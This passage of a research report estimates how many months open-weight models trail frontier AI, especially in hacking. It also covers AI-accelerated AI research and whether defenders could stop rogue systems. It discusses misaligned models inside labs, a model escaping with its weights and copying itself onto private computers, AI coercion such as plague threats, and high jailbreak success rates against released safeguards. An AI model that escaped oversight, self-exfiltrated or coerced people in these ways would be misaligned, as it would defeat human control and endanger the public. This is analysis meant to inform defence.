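| CAISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Jan 2023–Oct 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Jan–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | Oct 2026 | 6–7 months |
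| Mozilla, length of task | Sept 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Nov 2026 | 2 months |
| Raschka, the same model a month later | Dec 2026 | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag depends partly on what counts as a match. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, meaning the closed model isn't significantly better. If the open model's central score had to be higher, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

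The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A figure taken on release day therefore shows the lag at its shortest, while Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

The same effect probably explains why Epoch AI's figure for the hacking lag is longer than the lag between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe it as the gap between the best open model in October and the closed models of six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for nearly two months by then, so the lag on its release day would have been about five months.

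Even on the day an open model is released, a single lag figure can understate how long people waited for some capabilities. Suppose closed models reach three levels of ability in January, March and May, and a single open model reaches all three in July. The open model lags by two months at the highest level it matches, but anyone who depended on open models waited four months for the middle level and six for the lowest. The comparison across 17 benchmarks counts such waits separately, which is one reason its figures are long. This method is better for measuring the exposure window, because a dangerous capability could appear at any of the three levels.

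The measured lag is even longer on tests with private questions, because developers can tune models to public benchmarks and public questions can end up in training data. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it scored 75 per cent on a public set of software problems, not far below GPT-5.5's 81. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 42 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on such work.

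The private figures may be somewhat too long, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's scores.

A model can match the frontier in one skill and be well behind in another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent.

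Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

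A general index is therefore a poor guide to the lag for a particular threat. For hacking, the direct tests of 2026 suggest that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier.

### Is the gap closing?

Estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimates of the gap in hacking ability fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability rose slightly. Across the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and then grew.

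Older comparisons depend even more on the choice of test. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model of July 2024, was 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. His data begin in May 2024, the month GPT-4o was released, so the true lag may have been longer. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* averages four benchmarks and finds that the same Llama model had only caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models matched GPT-4o with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

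Extending a short trend is riskier still. Dborin's *Prediction* examines a popular chart from June 2026 whose trend line showed the lag of open models reaching zero on 3 December. The average lag across 18 benchmarks, however, had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was three months behind on Raschka's measure.

### What helps open models catch up

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes the process with a short formula:

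p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The variable i is the money a developer spends on training compute, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function fₕ converts money into computing operations and improves as chips give more operations per dollar. The function fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods.

Progress in either function lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, which lets more developers reach it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Progress also raises the performance a given investment buys, which helps every developer, including the leader. This is called the performance effect.

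More efficient training alone probably can't explain a lag of a few months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, after training with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many. In image classification, better methods halved the computing needed every nine months. At that rate, an elevenfold reduction would take more than two and a half years.

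The comparison is rough because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and language models may be improving faster than image classifiers did. Still, the followers probably had other help.

One possible source is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so avoids much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, which said that models made through unauthorised distillation by foreign developers appear comparable to the original on select benchmarks but lack its full performance. Lebovic replies that this was no longer consistently true, and gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

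Followers also learn from published research. OpenAI first showed that a model could be trained to reason with o1-preview. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described in a paper how it had trained the model to do the same. Other developers could then use the method without rediscovering it, and could also start from DeepSeek's weights and skip the most expensive part of training.

A developer can make rapid progress even without repeating the expensive first stage of training that produces a base model. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, and that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 through further training on a wider range of longer tasks. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench. About two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, though the two testers may have used different settings.

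### What keeps the leaders ahead

Besides the performance effect, *Increased Compute Efficiency* describes two other advantages of the largest developers. They have raised their spending faster than other developers, and they keep some of their best methods secret. Both make their lead larger than the simple formula predicts.

Access to chips favours American developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which produces most of the strongest open models.

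Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also gain an advantage by training continuously on feedback from their paying users. Someone who runs an open model privately sends its developer no such feedback, and usually no money. According to the newsletter, the long-term gap depends more on who can afford to keep investing than on who has the ability.

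Leading models have less room to pull ahead on tasks where performance has a ceiling. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so no future model could be far ahead on that test. Some defensive work might reach a similar ceiling. If an open model could find every serious flaw in a program, a stronger model would find no more. But Interconnects observes that, for now, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models cut the cost of tasks that closed models can already do.

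### From data centre to home computer

A published model may still be too large for most people to run themselves. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, ten times the memory of the best gaming graphics card of 2025.

Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that also holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But the finding concerns general performance and predates the AI agents of 2026, which have to sustain much longer tasks.

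People who can't run a large model can rent one by the hour or by the amount of text it processes. AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices, though V4-Pro was much less capable at the task. A small company could therefore afford to use an open model well before it could run one on its own machines.

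Running a model at home or in the office matters more for privacy. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside provider, and a criminal may not want a hosting company to see how they use the model. Once the model fits on an ordinary computer, no company can monitor its use or cut off access.

### Delaying, restricting and withholding weights

The lag also depends on when developers choose to release a finished model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that during that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use, after acknowledging that it could not control what people did with them.

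Those partners got a two-week head start over criminals waiting for the download. That is enough time to find many flaws, but probably not to repair them all and get the fixes to users.

The safeguards did little to extend it. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build exploits.

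Other developers withhold their models' weights. Alibaba, which has published many open models, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max a year earlier. Meta, whose Llama models once led open release, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface it controls. Amazon, by contrast, published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December.

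Decisions by a few companies can therefore change the lag a great deal. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. If all Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights before the autumn, the lag that day could have been almost twice as long, with no change in what anyone knew how to build.

Governments could also force such a change. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, though Mozilla's September edition says Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban in one country would do little to stop developers elsewhere from publishing open models.

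### Time before the clock starts

The main limitation of these estimates is that they leave out the time before a closed model's release. A developer may also never release its most capable model. Epoch AI and Raschka warn that unreleased models could make the true gap longer.

Even a model's release date can be unclear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. The comparison with GLM-5.3 starts from that announcement, but Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so he would not count from a limited release.

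In the exposure window, the access lag for a criminal who depends on open release is the time the model stays unreleased plus the open-release lag. If a laboratory kept a model to itself for three months (an invented figure) and an open model matched it five months after release, the criminal would wait eight months. A misaligned model inside the laboratory would have had its capabilities for all eight.

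## How much capability can a lead of a few months contain?

A criminal who waits for an open-weight model is a few months behind the frontier, and so is a defender who depends on one. How much that matters depends on how far the frontier moves in those months. The usual measure of that progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### From months to task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. The study timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour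 task in minutes when it succeeds.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The time horizons of frontier models have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it had fallen to about 110 days (3.6 months) by November 2026. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

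If the leader is L months ahead and horizons double every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. The table below uses the recent doubling time and the historical one of about seven months. The last column assumes the leader's horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Lead | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months | Follower's horizon |
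|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 | 12 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 | 7 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 2.7 | 4 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 | 3 hours |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference to a two-month lead and a threefold difference to a lead of a year.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is also more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If the doubling time is within 10 per cent of 3.6 months, the leader's time horizon is 2.0 to 2.4 times the follower's with a four-month lead, and 8 to 13 times with a one-year lead. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor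 of 2.3, but an error that scales every model's horizon equally doesn't change these ratios.

### Why twice the task length is not twice the harm

The curve above shows one reason why a ratio of 2.2 doesn't mean that the leader can do 2.2 times as much damage. With β set to 0.8 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at a one-hour task 93 per cent of the time, and a model four months behind it succeeds 88 per cent of the time. On a 27-hour task, the figures are 50 and 35 per cent. If an attacker can try the longer task on five similar targets, with independent chances, they get at least one success 97 per cent of the time with the better model and 88 per cent with the other, so a four-month lead helps this attacker rather little.

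When an attack needs a skill that only the leader has, the ratio understates the lead instead, because no multiple of task length can express the difference between never succeeding and succeeding half the time. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on a general index, which converts to a ratio of about 1.8. On ExploitBench, however, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest closed models managed in about half of the tasks.

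The same ratio between time horizons can also represent different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that flat region, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, so a given ratio probably represents a more consistent gain for today's frontier models than for those of a few years ago.

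Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such scale can work. One degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. On that view, the table above only converts months into task length.

The benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the length of research task that AI completes inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If AI improves more slowly at messy work than at benchmark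 tasks, the column for a seven-month doubling time may be the better guide to messy work.

METR's November update found that models were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Hacking is closer to the tasks on which AI improves fastest, because a program can check whether an exploit works. But a longer hacking campaign also involves choosing targets, staying hidden and deciding when to stop, and a lead measured on coding tasks may not carry over to those skills.

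### The time models spend unreleased

For a rogue system inside the developer's laboratory, the time a model spends unreleased adds to the lead. In the previous section's hypothetical example, this lengthened the lead from five months to eight, which raises the ratio from 2.6 to 4.7 at the recent doubling time.

Developers seldom publish when a model first became usable inside the company. A few cases from 2026 give partial dates.

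The longest interval, four to five months, is between the restricted launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April and the open release of GLM-5.3. At the recent doubling time, capability grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 over that interval. The interval leaves out the weeks before April when only Anthropic's staff had the model, because nobody outside the company can count them.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a much shorter period of restricted access. Only selected users could reach it on 30 September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and Google opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The selected users therefore had a 13-day lead, equivalent to an increase of about 9 per cent in the length of tasks AI can complete. Even that overstates their lead, since Argon had only equalled the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

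A third case comes from METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which includes some internal ones. The blogger dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal models shared dates with public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the chart's trend of 29 points a year, this is about three weeks of progress. This estimate is a reader's inference from a graph and depends on a guess that each pair were versions of one underlying model. Because the paired models have the same date, the comparison also can't show how long Anthropic had them before then.

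Some internal models have no public equivalent yet. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published training figures for several of the company's models, including an unreleased one, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. He gave a score from early in training, which nobody outside the company can convert into months of lead.

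This evidence is very thin. The intervals range from two weeks to five months and measure different things: a gap in scores, a staged launch, and the wait for an open model. Developers also choose which models to disclose, so a list like this would omit any model that a company permanently keeps for its own research. Such a model matters most for a rogue system inside the laboratory.

Outsiders can also be slow to learn what risks a company's internal models pose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

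### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A developer that is ahead can extend its lead if its AI helps build the next model. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. Over eleven weeks ending on 29 October, METR staff worked inside the company with access to internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

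Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's version of a general capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up was 1.4 times. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

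Internal models account for part of the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone but not the data that includes internal models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then build still better ones.

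Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

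Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of capability growth would imply a much larger change in how fast researchers work. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each supplied half of the old growth and computing keeps growing as before, methods have to supply three times what they used to for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

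Researchers also need computing for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment computing matter equally, so discoveries come at a rate proportional to

√(labour × experiment computing)

Tripling that rate through labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

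But the estimate is very sensitive to the measured acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 than 2. With 1.3, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6 instead of nine.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), however, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI had taken over some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment.

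Seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the Google DeepMind executive who had announced Argon's public release, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His statement is hard to compare with the report's, since he gave no figure and the report measured overall pace. Both could be true, because if new discoveries are getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute more each year just to keep progress steady.

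OpenAI falls between the two. In September its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person days. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

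Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures that mainly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can check the answers, so the gains may not extend to other work.

Overall, there is a good case for some acceleration in checkable technical work, but the case for a doubling rests mainly on one company and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

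### When would a lead become decisive?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a project achieve complete world domination. To judge whether a project could get one, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the passage from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it, with the usual time gap between the leading project and its nearest rival.

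A leader two months ahead of its rival would finish a week-long takeoff before the rival began, but in a thirty-year takeoff the two would have nearly equal technology throughout. Bostrom thinks a single winner is likely if takeoff takes hours or days and unlikely if it takes decades. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

Current evidence puts AI in that uncertain middle. Cotra's "naive" extrapolation of compounding acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. She presents this as what would happen if nothing interrupted the trend, and most of the assumptions could fail. But even a one-year takeoff would be about three times as long as a four-month open-release lag, and far longer than the gap between leading companies in cases such as Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Rivals would be well into their own takeoffs before the leader finished.

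Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that a gradual takeoff doesn't remove the danger. As progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months contains more of it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lead is a factor of 2.2. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same lead would be a factor of 4.7, and at 0.9 months it would be 22.

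The record of open models gives this some support on a small scale. Epoch AI's average lag went only from three months to four, while task horizons went from doubling about every seven months to doubling about every four. In task length, users of open models went from being behind by a factor of about 1.3 to about 2.2. (The lag and the horizon come from different tests, so this is only a rough comparison.)

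Kokotajlo's argument depends on followers speeding up less than the leader. If the doubling time halves and the lag also halves, to two months, the ratio is still 2.2. Followers speed up when they can rent the leader's public models, train on those models' answers or read how other developers did it. They get the internal model that does the leader's research later, if at all. A laboratory that kept its best research model to itself would therefore benefit most from this effect.

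In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that many people are already using. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In that case, the leader's competitors would already have had powerful AI for years when the strongest systems arrive.

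The staggered releases of 2026 fit this picture fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a jump in hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's in the same month. Google's Argon shows that a laboratory can also catch up from well behind. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 30 for Google's previous model of that class, and caught up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google says it did this without significant help from AI-accelerated research.

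But continuous progress doesn't guarantee that defenders can keep up. Horizons could double every week instead of every 3.6 months and still be growing continuously. Christiano's argument also depends on the slightly worse systems being in wide use. A company that uses its best models mainly for its own research gives outsiders little chance to adapt to them, and most organisations are slow to adopt even the models they can buy.

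Researchers at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, have modelled the feedback loop directly. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask what happens if AI does all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. The result depends on a quantity r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In a simplified version of the model, each doubling of software takes

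2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. At an invented r of 1.5, for example, every doubling takes about 21 per cent less time. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, twice as many AI researchers on the same chips make discoveries only √2 times as fast, and the multiplier becomes 2^(1/r − ½). At the same r of 1.5, each doubling then takes 12 per cent longer than the one before, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to keep accelerating. This simple model of the compute bottleneck may be too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers might choose better experiments.

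Davidson and Tom Houlden allow for many values of r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guess that full automation has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. At a seven-month doubling time, three years of progress would multiply task length by 35. A rival that began such a year four months behind could fall very far back unless it soon automated its own research or copied the results.

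### How much of a lead can followers copy?

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more to recent growth in capabilities than extra computing power had. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

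Those statements fit together if a lead has two parts. One is knowledge of how to train a better model, which a rival can get from a published paper, a departing employee or a theft. If training runs are fairly small, the rival doesn't need the world's largest data centre to use that knowledge. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, judging by its redactions. The other part is the capacity to run thousands of experiments to find the next method, which takes chips that a rival can't copy.

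Followers should therefore be able to reach a past frontier quickly while staying behind the current one, much as open models have. A leader could break this pattern if it made discoveries faster than they leaked, which would require either a lot of computing power or an r high enough to make up for not having it.

A misaligned model that still does research inside its developer's laboratory can benefit from all of the developer's chips and possibly influence its own successors. If it escapes with a copy of its parameters, it keeps its knowledge but loses the chips, and its lead then depends on what it can obtain outside. Suppose it leaves eight months ahead of open models and can't improve itself. Its advantage over them in task length starts at a factor of 4.7, falls to 2.2 after four months, and is gone after eight. The developer's later models overtake it sooner.

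## Would defenders with equal tools hold their ground?

The hopeful view is that once a rogue system has lost its capability lead, defenders should win because there are so many more of them. This view depends on five premises: defenders have comparable AI, they have more resources, attackers have no large built-in advantage, defenders will use their tools, and they can trust those tools.

### One per cent against ninety-nine

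In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the rest. He asks whether, in the long run, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would go to things humans like.

Defenders with equal tools would hold their ground if the strategy-stealing assumption is true. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a similar strategy that would gain them about as much. "Stealing" means copying. If the unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, for example, an AI that works for humans can make the same kind of trades for them. The humans' influence also has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

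The 99 per cent figure comes from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. The players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose there are 1,000 players and ten of them form a hostile group. The other 990 can split into 99 groups of ten, each choosing its moves the same way as the hostile group. All 100 groups are then in the same position, so the hostile one can expect no more than a hundredth of the prize.

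The guarantee is weaker when the majority's size is not a whole multiple of the hostile group's. Against a hostile group with 30 per cent of the players, the majority can form only two groups of that size, so it can be sure of two-thirds of the prize rather than 70 per cent. A 60 per cent majority can be sure of only half. A group without a majority has no guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, the prize goes to whoever makes the most popular move, so a majority that acts together can take nearly everything.

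The majority can't copy a strategy without knowing what it is. Taylor also points out that the right move in the real world depends on circumstances, such as where a player is, and that it isn't obvious how to adapt someone else's strategy. Both problems are worse in a fast attack, since defenders may learn the strategy only after it has worked.

Copying is also a poor description of defence. A hospital can copy a rogue system's way of earning money, but it gains nothing by copying a break-in. Christiano acknowledges that a large coalition can do better than copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority" from doing something bad.

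He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. Several others also bear on defence. Humans need food, air and a working ecosystem, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make an equivalent threat. (Machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be a weakness.) A small group that doesn't mind destroying the world could demand half of it in return for leaving it intact. Unaligned AIs with simple goals might also find it easier to agree among themselves than humans do.

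The share of resources each side devotes to influencing the future can matter too. If the AI devotes all of its resources and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point.

### Byrnes's case against relying on good AI

Steve Byrnes is much less hopeful in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones. His reasons are that some technologies favour attack, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it defend them, its resources are limited, and responsible owners will be reluctant to use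 it aggressively.

Suppose a rogue system has copied itself onto thousands of private computers. A good AGI might be able to break into all of them and delete the copies. But that would be a crime in most countries, and few companies would order it even to prevent a disaster, while the rogue system can act without regard for the law or a company's approval.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remedies he considers feasible are extreme: forcibly stopping anyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that humans can't correct, or building a vast defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks the world is unlikely to adopt any of them.

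His argument and Christiano's are partly compatible. A majority that holds 99 per cent of resources may be able to stop a minority, but it must also be willing to do so soon enough.

### Comparable AI and greater resources

The first premise is roughly true for defenders with early access to frontier models. Those who depend on open models are typically four to seven months behind in hacking ability. But comparable AI also has to do what its owners want. In Christiano's example, if every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would make sense only for someone who wanted that too.

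In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Wei Dai objects that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its user's short-term wishes would also respect the user's mistakes, which an unaligned rival could exploit. Christiano replies that the user only has to ask for flexible influence and continued control over it. In his view, the AI can work out which resources are worth having because its training would draw on a still smarter AI that knows whatever an unaligned AI knows. This answers Dai only if the training works, which would require solving the alignment problem.

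Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, gives another argument for the first premise. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and it lists nanobots among the emerging technologies of 2030. Buterin argues that efficiency gains on that scale would also help people deploy countermeasures to biological attack. This is a good objection to any scenario that gives advanced technology only to the attacker, but organisations would still need time to adopt the countermeasures.

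Humans start with almost all the resources. One commenter on Christiano's essay wonders how the world would arrive at a split of 99 to 1 in humans' favor, since people who failed to solve alignment and deployed AI anyway would probably lose most of their resources to it. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources than they do.

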